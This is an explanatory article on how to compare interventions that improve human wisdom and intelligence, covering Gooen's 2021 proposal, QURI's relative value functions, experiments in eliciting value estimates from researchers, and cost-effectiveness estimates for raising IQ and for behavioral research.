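# How to compare interventions that improve human wisdom and intelligence

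## Gooen's 2021 proposal and the first objections

Many kinds of work aim to help people think better. Teachers of rationality train individuals to notice their own biases, forecasting platforms gather probabilities about future events from many people, and neurotechnology companies are trying to connect brains to computers. A donor who wants to support such work has to choose between projects that seem to have little in common. Prioritization research studies such choices, comparing ways of doing good to decide where money and effort should go. It is central to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that achieve the most for their cost.

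*Prioritisation*, a beginner's guide, describes a procedure that starts with setting the goal, the scope and the criteria for judging options. Researchers then list many options by surveying people or searching documents, assess each one against the criteria using data or judgement, and calculate overall scores. They discuss what the scores leave out before anyone acts on them. These steps are simple in outline but much harder to carry out, partly because the questions are moral as well as empirical. Dalton argues in *Prioritization and economics* that economics can give such problems a structure, and that this structure shows they are harder than they first seem.

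In 2021 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that works on forecasting and estimation, proposed that effective altruists apply this kind of research to the "wisdom and intelligence" of humanity. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gooen set out a goal and a long list of options, but left the criteria, scores and ranking for later research.

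### The argument for a shared scale

Gooen observed that very different interventions can have the same useful effect. A training program that rids voters and officials of some cognitive biases leads them to make better political decisions, and so does a forecasting system that gives them better predictions. Each intervention also has its own benefits, but the benefits that come from better political decisions can be compared directly.

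Gooen also wanted to avoid duplicated effort. While trying to estimate the value of forecasting research, Gooen repeatedly had to ask how much it would matter if humanity became wiser and more intelligent. That question lies well outside forecasting, and researchers in education or neurotechnology would each have to answer it separately. Gooen thought one research effort should work on it for all of them.

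Gooen gave no formula, but the reasoning can be written as one. Suppose an intervention costs c dollars, raises humanity's wisdom and intelligence by W, and has side benefits S that arise in other ways. If each unit of wisdom and intelligence is worth V, the good done per dollar is (W × V + S) / c. When side benefits are small, V scales the value of every intervention equally, so a donor can rank them by W / c without knowing V. A donor would need V to compare the whole field with something else, such as malaria prevention.

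This only works if someone counts the side benefits separately wherever they are large. Antidepressants, which are on Gooen's list, relieve suffering whether or not they improve anyone's judgement. A unit of W must also be worth about the same in a schoolchild, a cabinet minister or a committee. Much of the criticism that followed was, in effect, doubt about this second condition.

Gooen considered the comparison urgent because effective altruists were already expanding their work on rationality, forecasting and institutional decision-making, while mostly ignoring brain-computer interfaces and fundamental improvements to the internet. They might invest heavily in one field and discover ten years later that another would have been better. Gooen described the list of candidates as an early brainstorm and divided it into four groups.

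| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human and organizational | Teaching rationality; research on cognitive biases; learning what made research environments such as Bell Labs productive |
| Cultural and political | Protections for journalists; the spread of liberalism; epistemic security, meaning the protection of a society's capacity to form reliable beliefs |
| Software and quantitative | Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus; note-taking and scientific software; AI tools for research |
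| Hardware and medical | Drugs and cleaner air that improve thinking; embryo selection; brain-computer interfaces |

### What Gooen claimed, and how tentatively

Gooen summarized the case in five claims. First, "wisdom and intelligence", or something very similar, is a meaningful and helpful category. Second, researchers can meaningfully compare the interventions within it. Third, this research is challenging but probably tractable, and not dramatically harder than prioritization in global health or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe). Fourth, people had done little of it, especially in public. Fifth, the interventions are promising enough to justify significant work on comparing them.

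The first claim depends on a term that Gooen defined only in a footnote, while expressing doubts about the wording. The term covers the overlapping benefits of the listed interventions, which Gooen expected to be some combination of calibration, accuracy on key beliefs, the ability to do intellectual work efficiently and effectively, and knowledge about important things. (A person is well calibrated if, for instance, the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) Because the definition depends on the list, adding or removing an intervention could change which benefits overlap, and therefore what researchers are supposed to measure. The four components could also change independently. For example, a course might improve calibration but not knowledge, while an online encyclopedia might do the reverse. Ranking the two would require a weight for each component, and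 Gooen proposed none.

Gooen defended the feasibility of the research by pointing to global health. GiveWell, which evaluates charities by their cost-effectiveness, faced skepticism for similar reasons in its early years. Quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life and state of health in one number so that a year in full health counts as one, also took a long time to be accepted. Gooen noted that effective altruists had since accumulated hundreds of person-years of experience in prioritization and at least a dozen projects on particular domains, including animal and climate charities.

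The analogy gives good reason to be patient but less reason to be confident. Researchers who calculate quality-adjusted life years start with deaths and illnesses, which health systems and surveys record, and then argue about how to weight them. There is no comparable record of how well humanity reasons. Gooen conceded that there were no good ways to measure wisdom and intelligence, and named measuring group wisdom as a possible early research direction.

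Gooen wrote with longtermism in mind, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Gooen thought similar research could be valuable to people who do not share that view, but that the rates at which they discount future benefits would constrain it heavily. Many of the listed interventions might take decades to produce benefits.

### Whether areas or projects should be compared

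Gooen posted the proposal on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, and readers responded on both. One commenter accepted most of the argument but thought it also assumed that whole categories of intervention differ enough in long-term impact for a ranking of categories to be useful. This commenter expected much more variation between individual projects than between areas. The commenter also argued that areas are hard to evaluate in isolation because they complement each other, so success in one tends to accompany success in others. The commenter suggested investing across all of them and judging each grant proposal on its merits.

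Gooen agreed that funders would probably want to support several areas, perhaps all of them, but expected some to be much better than others. Gooen thought it likely enough that one area deserved 70% of the funding and that several others deserved less than 5% of the remainder. These figures were guesses, and Gooen allowed that most of the areas might be roughly equal. Gooen suggested that the field would then need more prioritization research in total, because researchers could not safely overlook any area.

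That last step is not convincing. If the areas are roughly equal, a donor loses little by picking the wrong one, and it is more useful to evaluate individual projects, as the commenter had proposed. Suppose that the best project in any area does ten times as much good as an ordinary one, and that one area is twice as good as another at every level. The best project in the weaker area then does five times as much good as an ordinary project in the stronger one. If the two ratios were reversed, choosing the right area would matter more. The disagreement is therefore about whether projects within an area differ more than the areas themselves do, and nobody in the discussion had measured either difference. As a cheap first step, Gooen suggested surveying longtermists about how important and tractable they considered each area.

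### Whether small experiments would teach more

A commenter on LessWrong thought the field was too young for conventional cost-effectiveness analysis, and suggested that about 15 experimental grants of $5,000 to $15,000 each ($75,000 to $225,000 in total) might yield more information for the money. The commenter added that it was probably best to combine the two, with experiments and analysis informing each other.

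Gooen replied that choosing which experiments to fund already requires some prioritization, and that only a few of the listed areas allow experiments on that scale. A $15,000 experiment on embryo selection or brain implants does seem unlikely to reveal much. People had also already run many experiments in this area, often at much greater expense, and Gooen could not see obvious, exciting ones left to fund. The exchange ended amicably, though Gooen still wanted more research into whether experiments were the right path, which the commenter thought more experiments should settle.

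Small grants would also not remove the need for a common scale. Fifteen experiments might produce results in different units, such as forecasting scores, exam marks and hours saved by researchers. A funder could learn whether each project worked and still not know which to expand.

### Whose wisdom, and to what end

Another LessWrong commenter objected that intelligence and wisdom are properties of individual people, yet several items on the list concern groups. The commenter suggested that improving group decisions may be different enough from improving individual decisions to belong in a separate field. Gooen replied that "of humanity" referred to humanity as a whole. Gooen expected the two kinds of work to overlap considerably and was open to separate research projects, although it seemed early to decide. The same commenter asked how new the field was, given that mathematicians and economists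 had long ago produced probability theory and the idea of expected value. Gooen did not dispute the progress of the last few hundred years, but said there was no formal effort to decide which kinds of further progress to pursue.

The distinction between individuals and groups affects the calculation. Another reader noted that if a few decision-makers will shape the long-run future, identifying them and improving their judgement and benevolence could be extremely valuable. Better mechanisms for coordination could matter more if the future depends on many actors who both compete and cooperate. The value of the same increase in wisdom would then depend on who received it, so V would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

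In a related criticism, one commenter argued that it is often clear what would serve the common good, but society fails to do it because many individuals do not want to. Gooen agreed that wisdom and intelligence would matter less if this were the usual situation, but considered such cases highly unusual. In Gooen's experience, most large coordination problems involve a good deal of confusion, deception and stupidity. Neither side offered evidence beyond general impressions. The main obstacle could well vary from one problem to another, in which case the value of better reasoning would depend heavily on which problems people applied it to.

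Another objection is that intelligent people may pursue bad ends. A commenter compared this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and noted that highly intelligent people in history had worked toward completely different aims. The commenter still expected a more intelligent humanity to be better at containing the harm that such people do. Gooen chose the wording partly because of this worry, believing it much safer to improve the wisdom and intelligence of humanity than the intelligence of many individuals in isolation. The more "wisdom" includes good aims and the ability to cooperate, the weaker the objection becomes, but the harder it is to measure what an intervention has achieved.

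Some readers doubted that particular interventions worked at all. One suggested that the San Francisco Bay Area rationality community owed its apparent strengths to the aptitude and motivation of the people it attracted, in which case copying its institutions elsewhere would achieve little. Any program whose participants choose to join raises the same question of counterfactual value, meaning the difference between what happened with the program and what would have happened without it. Gooen agreed that the existing community accounted for much of the value, and had left recruitment off the list because whether it belonged there depended too much on the definition. Another reader doubted that the whole field was promising enough, arguing that social habits are hard to change, that attempts to change them provoke political resistance, and that little time may remain before artificial general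 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive work. Others pointed out that medical and hardware interventions need not change a culture.

### An earlier ranking

Hauke Hillebrandt, who had done some prioritization of this kind, replied to Gooen's claim that little of it existed. Hillebrandt's *Decreasing populism and improving democracy, evidence-based policy, and rationality* (2021) reviewed what a philanthropist could fund in those areas. Hillebrandt wrote an early version in 2020, with funding from a group called legacies.now, and published the review in July 2021. Gooen called the review extremely relevant.

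The review judges problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, a framework common in effective altruism. For importance, Hillebrandt collected estimates of the damage populism does, such as a cost of roughly $90 billion to $250 billion for Brexit. For neglectedness, the review uses a rule of thumb that the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, so a dollar does about ten times as much in a field with $500,000 as in one with $5 million. General education did badly on this criterion because governments already spend heavily on it. Economic policy did badly on tractability, even though Hillebrandt thought populism had largely economic causes. One reader disputed the judgement about tractability, citing an interview in which Alexander Berger of the foundation Open Philanthropy counted its work on macroeconomic policy as a big win.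 Hillebrandt doubted that a few million dollars of advocacy could move central banks' interest rates by much.

Hillebrandt rated three broad causes as particularly promising: improving rationality, improving institutional decision-making, and evidence-based policy. Hillebrandt described the ranking of causes as a product of "qualitative subjective impressions" and the whole review as a rough guide. The review also ranks specific funding opportunities, meaning existing organizations or researchers that could use money soon. The top choice was the Initiative on Global Markets at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, which regularly polls a panel of leading economists on economic policy. A donor could pay to expand the panel, perhaps into other subjects such as health. Hillebrandt reasoned that economic policy based on expert consensus should be "robustly positive".

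The choice partly reflects the review's definitions. Hillebrandt counted a policy as populist if it was anti-democratic, illiberal or anti-technocratic, and the last of these includes proposals that go against expert opinion. A poll of experts therefore counters populism in that sense almost by definition. Under Gooen's goal, its supporters would also have to show that the polls make policymakers' or voters' beliefs more accurate. One of the review's few cost figures, about five cents per view for educational videos by the studio Kurzgesagt, has the same gap, because it doesn't show how many viewers reason better afterwards.

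Gooen's claim therefore holds, but only because Gooen wrote "little" and not "none". Hillebrandt compared several of the same options, including forecasting platforms, public education in rationality and better institutions, but judged them mainly as remedies for populism and left out the hardware and medical group. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Democracy* also lists a longtermist framework by Tom Barnes for evaluating democracy-related interventions, published the day after Hillebrandt's review. Neither title covers the full range Gooen had in mind. Qualitative impressions like Hillebrandt's can also rank causes without showing whether the best is worth twice or fifty times as much as the next, which a donor dividing a budget between them needs to know.

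## Putting unlike interventions on one scale

To say how many times better one intervention is than another, researchers usually measure both in the same unit. QURI has argued that this works for similar items but fails for unlike ones, partly because no unit suits them all. An IQ point might suit a drug that sharpens thinking, and a WELLBY (a well-being-adjusted life year) might suit an antidepressant, but neither is a natural measure of a forecasting platform. Researchers could use a different unit for each cluster of items and convert between them, but they would need rules for which items go with which unit, and they would have to pick the units before finding out which ones work.

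### What a single unit leaves out

Even a unit that covers everything loses information. QURI's example is the value of giving $1 to an average person, measured in minutes of healthy life. Incomes vary and the exchange rate between money and health is very uncertain, so an estimator might see a 90% chance that the value lies between 0.001 and 100 minutes. The range for $5 would then be 0.005 to 500 minutes. Someone who saw only these two ranges might conclude that $1 has a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5. Dividing the $5 estimate by the $1 estimate as if they were unrelated gives a ratio anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000, but the correct ratio is about 5.

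The mistake comes from ignoring that both ranges are wide for the same reason, which is uncertainty about how much health a dollar buys. If $1 turns out to buy a lot of health, $5 buys about five times as much. The two estimates are therefore correlated, but lists of values in a single unit almost never include correlations. Similarly, a donor may have little idea how much good forecasting does for humanity and still know that one forecasting platform is better than another.

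### How relative value functions work

QURI instead proposes estimating the ratios between items' values directly, using a relative value function. This is a small program that takes any two items and returns an estimate, with its uncertainty, of how many times more valuable one is than the other.

An estimator gives one item a value of 1, then values each further item relative to one already on the list. In QURI's demonstration, $5 is worth 4.7 to 5 times as much as $1, a 0.001% chance of death is as bad as losing $10 to $10,000, and a 0.005% chance of death is 4.7 to 5 times as bad as a 0.001% chance. Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimation, turns each range into a set of random samples and reuses those samples wherever the range appears. To calculate the ratio between two items, the program divides one item's samples by the other's, pair by pair, so any uncertainty the items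 share cancels out.

Running the function on every pair of items produces a table of ratios. A list in a single unit is one line of that table. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, but the estimator only has to supply 99 linking estimates, and the program calculates the rest.

People can also build separate tables and join them later if the tables share an item. If X is in one table, Y is in the other and M is in both, the ratio of X to Y is the ratio of X to M multiplied by the ratio of M to Y. QURI expects joined tables to be less accurate than a function written as a whole, but often accurate enough. Separate tables also let people who disagree share their work. For example, two estimators may disagree about whether climate projects matter more than projects to reduce nuclear risk, but agree on most of the ratios within each group.

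### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder is considering two forecasting tools, A and B, and an education program. An estimator who has watched people use both tools thinks B is worth 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as A. Comparing a forecasting tool with an education program is much harder, so the estimator can say only that A is worth 0.01 to 100 times as much as the program. These two invented ranges are enough to fill the table below, where each cell shows the value of the row's item divided by the value of the column's item.

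| | Tool A | Tool B | Education program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1 | 0.4 to 0.67 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Tool B | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 0.02 to 200 |
| Education program | 0.01 to 100 | 0.005 to 50 | 1 |

Measured in education programs, each tool's value is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The range for the ratio of their values stays narrow because the same conversion factor, k, applies to both. If A is worth k programs and B is worth 2k, then B is worth twice as much as A whatever k is. A funder who had only the right-hand column and treated its entries as unrelated would conclude that B could be worth anywhere from about 0.003 to 1,300 times as much as A, with a 43% chance that A was the better tool.

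The funder should choose B if the tools cost the same, but A does more good per dollar if B costs three times as much. Choosing between either tool and the education program is as hard as before, because storing the estimates differently can't narrow a conversion factor that ranges from 0.01 to 100. That requires learning more about what forecasting and education achieve. The format therefore helps most with choices within an area, but using Gooen's 2021 list of interventions also requires choosing between areas.

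*Google Sheets -> Squiggle Experiment* (2023), a code notebook, uses the same method to combine real lists of papers and software. It multiplies the value of every software item by one factor, which ranges from 0.1 to 100.

### Costs and limits

One commenter on QURI's proposal suspected that the full table was redundant, since anyone could calculate it from a single line. Gooen replied that this works only for someone who has kept the correlations, which is very difficult in a plain list. Another worry was that people contradict themselves, for example by valuing an apple and a banana at five cherries each but an apple at two bananas. Gooen answered that code makes it easy to keep a table consistent. However, the code calculates most of the ratios, so the estimator doesn't judge them directly and contradictions in their judgement may go unnoticed.

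QURI expected the format to be expensive at first because it needs software to store and display the functions, estimators who can program, and audiences who can interpret the results. It thought AI-written code might reduce these costs substantially. As with other cost-benefit analyses, the method requires a clear account of what would happen otherwise, and its results depend on how the estimator defines value. If two projects do the same job, funding both achieves less than the sum of their separate values. QURI suggested that later versions could allow for this by comparing whole sets of projects.

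Harmful interventions are also a problem, because a single ratio doesn't show whether the values are positive or negative. Two people might agree that one project has twice the effect of another while one of them believes that both do harm. Returning a pair of linked values instead of their ratio solves this but makes the output more complicated. Showing the signs would matter for Gooen's list, given the worry that greater intelligence may serve bad ends.

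### Six researchers and fifteen documents

A relative value function can't be better than the ratios that people put into it. QURI had already tested how well people supply these ratios in two experiments on elicitation (getting people to state their estimates as numbers in a structured way). In the first, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers, including Gooen, to value 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app to compare two documents at a time and estimate how many times as valuable one was as the other.

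Sempere had hoped to turn the answers into a trusted unit of research value. The researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, with an average of 7.6 across the group. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of documents were 2, 100 and 2, which implies that the last was 400 times as valuable as the first, but Yagudin said 33 when asked to compare those two directly.

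Sempere combined conflicting answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If three routes through a person's answers imply that one document is 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as another, the combined estimate is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. This suits ratios because "ten times as good" and "a tenth as good" average to 1, whereas the ordinary average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. The geometric mean doesn't work well when some values are negative, which caused difficulty in the second experiment.

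A wide range of values can be correct. Hillebrandt, commenting on the results, cited an argument that charities usually differ by a factor of 100 at most. Leech replied that a short wiki entry, compared with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue more than 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, which together make 11 orders of magnitude. Contradictions within one person's answers are harder to defend. Linch Zhang, another participant, reported having very little intuition about the impact of a piece of research before thinking deeply about it, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific consequences follow. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant. Sempere concluded that better ways to elicit estimates should come before any forecasting system built on them.

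### Moss's statistical model

The statistician's response to noisy answers is to model the noise. Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, assumed that each answer equals the true ratio, as that person sees it, multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple equation:

log(answer comparing i with j) = bᵢ − bⱼ + σε

Here bᵢ is the logarithm of document i's value, ε is random noise, and σ measures the size of the noise. With one document's value fixed at 1, linear regression finds the values that best fit all of a person's answers. The method works as long as a chain of comparisons connects every pair of documents.

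The estimate of σ also measures how inconsistent a researcher's answers were. Five of the six researchers scored between 0.86 and 1.04, which means that a typical answer was off by a factor of about two and a half. Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about nine, but dropped to 0.87 when Moss removed four unusual answers. Moss also measured agreement between the researchers' fitted values at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect, and was impressed by it, a more favorable view than Sempere's. The choice of documents helped raise that figure, because when a list runs from a forum comment to the foundation of information theory, people can agree well overall and still disagree about any two documents of similar quality.

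The combined estimates remained very uncertain. Moss estimated that Shannon's paper was 44 to 10,740 times as valuable as the reference document, a paper on how measures fail once people optimize for them. Moss doubted that even this range was right.

Sempere suggested letting future participants revise their answers until they were more consistent. Moss thought they should answer each question afresh, because trying to stay consistent makes later answers depend on earlier ones, and the regression can then no longer average out the errors. Moss also doubted that it was worth asking for ranges instead of single numbers, since the scatter of a person's answers already indicates their uncertainty. However, scatter measures only how much a person's answers vary, so someone who is consistently wrong about a document would have a low σ.

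### Nine grants and an hour of discussion

Later in 2022 Sempere asked six people to value nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. This time the participants gave ranges and used two methods. One was the app from the first experiment. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing their two sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour, and estimated again by dividing roughly 100 points among the grants.

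Sempere was surprised that the same person's 90% intervals for the same grant often did not overlap between the two methods. After the discussion, different people's intervals mostly overlapped. The six final intervals for a grant to the Oxford group later known as GovAI, which studied the global politics of AI, included 48 to 90, 41 to 124 and 20 to 180.

The participants may have learned from one another. After the first experiment, Leech had argued that large disagreements usually come from a fact that one person knows and the others don't, such as how few buyers of a famous book have read it. An hour's discussion is a good way to share such facts. But the participants were Sempere's friends and colleagues, and people in such a group may defer to whoever is most confident. Sempere had also given them all a briefing that contained some opinions, which could have drawn their estimates together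 before anyone spoke. He considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy and proposed checking it against a group working independently.

Overlap is also an easy test to pass when intervals are wide. One participant's final interval for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Dividing 100 points is a different task from multiplying ratios and may itself produce closer answers. For this reason, one participant ended up skeptical of pairwise comparisons and credited the agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants. Another called the results mediocre and the numbers, including their own, questionable, but thought the approach was promising if someone could improve it.

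The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere came to favor quick relative estimates for minor decisions and explicit models of how a project achieves its effect for important ones. In one example, Sempere guessed that there was a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reported half that, and got 0.52 after replacing the guesses with ranges. The estimate is fragile, but readers can see its steps and correct them, which they can't do with a bare statement that one grant is worth three times another.

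Participants in the two experiments compared research documents and AI safety grants. Neither experiment ranked wisdom and intelligence interventions as a class, and participants were not asked to compare, for example, a rationality course with a brain implant.

### From human estimates to language models

QURI's later work moved toward having AI do some of the estimating and checking. In January 2025 it released Squiggle AI, which uses language models to help people write Squiggle models, and a month later Gooen ran a $300 competition for rough quantitative models. In December 2025 QURI released RoastMyPost, which uses language models to check blog posts and research documents for factual errors, fallacies, bad arithmetic and broken links. In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, QURI acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms and recommended using the tool to flag possible problems for a human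 reviewer. One user found that it had marked a sentence as unsupported when most of the post was spent supporting it. Finding every error would still answer only part of Gooen's question, because an accurate document can be worth very little.

Gooen's *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025) deals more directly with unreliable judgement. Language models, like Sempere's researchers, give different answers when someone rephrases the question. Gooen proposed asking several models the same question in many wordings and from several simulated points of view, then averaging the answers and studying how they vary. At the prices of the time, 400 short queries cost between about 11 cents and $4, far less than an afternoon of six researchers' time. The main weakness resembles that of the grant experiment. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree closely on a wrong answer.

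In 2026 Gooen took on a project called "LLM Evaluation of Longtermist Strategy & Prioritization Documents" with the Foresight Institute, one of QURI's funders. The Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* profile lists the main work as LongtermWiki, a knowledge base that maps organizations, debates and track records in AI safety. Language models write its pages, rate them for importance and supply many of the numbers, some of which are the models' own guesses. LongtermWiki is therefore more a source of material for comparisons than a tested method of making them. The Unjournal (2026), which organizes public evaluations of research, built a similar prototype to help choose what to evaluate. It uses language models to score new papers on criteria such as relevance to decisions, and in April 2026 its makers described many of its suggestions as mediocre.

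QURI stopped new research and software development in June 2026, when Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Gooen cited limited computing budgets and concern that advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI has enough money to maintain its main tools, including the online service for Squiggle, for at least four years, so other researchers can still use Squiggle to write relative value functions.

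## Cost-effectiveness estimates for particular interventions

Researchers have also taken the more traditional approach of estimating the cost-effectiveness of single interventions, including efforts to raise children's IQ and a project in behavioral science. People still disagree about whether nearly $100 million of effective altruist funding for forecasting produced any benefit.

### The cost of an IQ point

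IQ is easier to measure than most of what Gooen hoped to improve, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum have given very low estimates of what it costs to raise. One commenter wrote that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. This charity tests paint for lead, which damages children's brains, and helps governments enforce limits on it. Another forum post estimated that iodine supplements add about 100 IQ points per $1 by preventing a deficiency that also harms brain development.

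In a summary of its 2024 model, which covers programs in 13 countries, LEEP estimates that it costs $4.49 to avert the equivalent of one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life, with a 90% interval of $0.78 to $12.93. The figure is in DALY equivalents because about 84% of the benefit is extra income, which LEEP converts into health by counting 2.5 years of income as one DALY.

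Estimates of how lead affects income rely on its effect on IQ. LEEP's first model, for Malawi, assumed that each IQ point raises earnings by 1%. Over a 40-year career, that adds 0.4 years of income, or 0.16 DALY-equivalents. The 13 programs' projected income benefits total 756,000 DALY-equivalents, which would correspond to about 4.7 million IQ points. Since the programs cost about $4 million, each point would cost about 85 cents. Discounting future income makes each point worth fewer DALY-equivalents, so the same total would correspond to more points, and each would cost less.

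The forum claim is therefore consistent with LEEP's figures, but nobody has measured those IQ points. LEEP projects that 46.6 million fewer children will live with lead paint by 2100, so the average gain in this reconstruction is a tenth of a point per child. A study testing a few thousand children couldn't detect a gain that small. The cost per IQ point is low because the programs spend about nine cents per child.

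Much also depends on guesses. LEEP found no evidence on how much of the lead exposure in poorer countries comes from paint, so it cut a US estimate of 70% to 20% for Malawi. It also guessed that Malawi would have enforced its paint standards eight years later without the charity's work. LEEP tested how such assumptions affect the cost, starting from a figure of $8 per DALY-equivalent. (Its headline estimate for Malawi was about $12.)

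| Assumption in the Malawi model | Original value | Alternative | New cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of childhood lead poisoning due to paint | 20% | 5% | $34 |
| | | 35% | $5 |
| Years by which LEEP brought enforcement forward | 8 | 4 | $12 |
| | | 12 | $7 |
| Extra earnings per IQ point | 1% | 0.5% | $15 |

The income figures in the Malawi model came from a 2013 study by Attina and Trasande, who used blood tests from 2008 or earlier. LEEP's *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?* repeats their calculation with newer data. The 2024 model is still mostly a prediction, because enforcement had not yet begun in most of the 13 countries.

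The iodine claim contains an arithmetic error. According to the post, $100 of supplements raises the IQ of about 185 children by 7 to 10 points each. That is 1,300 to 1,850 points in total, or 13 to 19 per dollar instead of the claimed 100. Even the corrected figure applies only if the children would otherwise have lacked iodine. Many governments already run iodine programs, as one reader pointed out, so a donor would have to find the places they miss.

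### What an IQ point is worth

*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* (2021), a review from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts the value of an IQ point in the United States at $10,600 to $13,100 over a lifetime. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

value of a point = percentage gain in earnings × present value of lifetime earnings

The review takes the first number, 1.4%, from a study that controlled for family background and behavior. The second number must then be about $760,000 to $940,000, after discounting future earnings by 3% a year.

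Published estimates of the increase in earnings associated with one IQ point range from 0.5% to 2.5%. A Swedish study that followed people from age 20 to 65 found that 15 more IQ points were associated with about 20% higher earnings, or roughly 1.3% per point. A Canadian study found at most about 0.5% for men and 0.7% for women, but it used only verbal IQ and controlled for traits such as inattention. Many American researchers use scores from a military entrance test in place of IQ. That test covers learned material such as trigonometry, and its scores closely track family income and status, so it can be hard to separate the effect of intelligence from that of upbringing.

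The dollar value doesn't transfer to poor countries. Where lifetime earnings have a present value of $20,000, a 1.4% gain is worth $280. The percentage may not transfer either, because the review draws only on high-income countries and much of the gain comes through education. A 1994 estimate attributed 72% of the effect to schooling, and a child who has to leave school early may lose much of that benefit. For Malawi, LEEP halved the 2% that Attina and Trasande had assumed. LEEP also converts years of income, rather than dollars, into DALYs, which treats a 1% raise as equally valuable to rich and poor people. This is a reasonable moral judgment, but it puts LEEP's results on a different scale from the American dollar values.

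An average gain also doesn't show who benefits. Raising everyone's IQ by one point has the same effect on the average as raising a tenth of the population by ten. *Consider raising IQ to do good*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that it matters whose IQ rises. Its writer's intuition was that gains among people with low IQs would do most to reduce violence, and gains among people with high IQs would do most for innovation. Removing lead and supplying iodine mainly help children whose development would otherwise suffer, while advocates of genetic enhancement want to increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people. Comparing these interventions by cost per IQ point would ignore that difference.

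Earnings are an even poorer measure of what Gooen had in mind. They reflect what employers will pay for, but a voter who learns to judge policies better may earn nothing extra, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Discounting also removes almost all long-term benefits from the calculation. At 3% a year, a benefit of $1 a century from now counts as about five cents. IQ also differs from good judgment. The forum essay cites research in which students with higher IQs were better at evaluating arguments but did no better on some tests of rationality. It also cites research that found people with higher IQs were more likely to underestimate their own biases.

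### Forecasting the value of behavioral research

LEEP could start from a known hazard, but funders of research usually have to decide before anyone knows whether a project will produce something useful. Falk Lieder, who researches how to improve human decision-making, developed a method for estimating a project's value at that stage. Lieder tested it on an online program that encourages people to help others, which the researcher Baumsteiger designed and published in 2019.

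The method relies on reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects. Lieder used only information available before the project began.

1. **Effect on behavior.** Results from 30 earlier comparisons suggested that a new program would increase helpful behavior by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.62. Follow-up studies suggested that half the effect would remain after about 500 days.
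2. **Effect on well-being.** Lieder converted the extra helpful acts into about 290 hours of happiness for each person who completed the program. Including the cost of advertising and running it, that came to about 140 hours per dollar.
3. **Total benefit.** After estimating how many people might eventually use the program, Lieder predicted 270 million hours of happiness, which the write-up equates to about 8 million WELLBYs.
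4. **Research cost.** Grants for similar projects suggested a cost of about $340,000.

Combining the ranges for benefits and costs gave an expected 35 WELLBYs per dollar. Lieder assessed the completed project at 7.5. The prediction was almost five times as high, which Lieder considered remarkably close given the uncertainty.

The third step appears to contain a mistake. A year has 8,760 hours, so 270 million hours is about 31,000 years. If a WELLBY is a full year of well-being, the figure of 8 million is about 260 times too high. Some researchers define a WELLBY as one point on a ten-point scale for a year, but even if every hour counted for ten points, the total would be about 310,000. The error could instead be in the hours, but at 290 hours per person, 8 million full years would require more than 200 million users, compared with about 930,000 for 270 million hours. With 31,000 years of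 benefit, the project would produce about 0.09 WELLBYs per dollar instead of 35.

The agreement between prediction and assessment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lieder used the same procedure in both to predict how widely people would use the program, so a mistake in that procedure would affect both results. The method estimated a more than 50% chance that the project would produce no value and a 25% chance that it would be more than ten times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. One outcome can't show whether probabilities like these are right, and Lieder proposed testing at least ten more projects.

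This estimate was for an intervention that leads people to help others more often, rather than to think better. Researchers could adapt its method to a course in rationality by collecting the effects of earlier courses and checking how quickly they fade. They would still have to estimate how much a better score on a reasoning test improves a person's decisions, and how much those decisions matter.

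A commenter objected to the way Lieder combined benefit and cost. Suppose a project will produce a benefit of 1 and is equally likely to cost 1 or 10. Lieder's measure, E[B/C], works out the benefit per dollar in each case and then averages the two:

E[B/C] = ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.55

(The commenter wrote 0.505, a slip.) The alternative is to divide the expected benefit by the expected cost:

E[B]/E[C] = 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18

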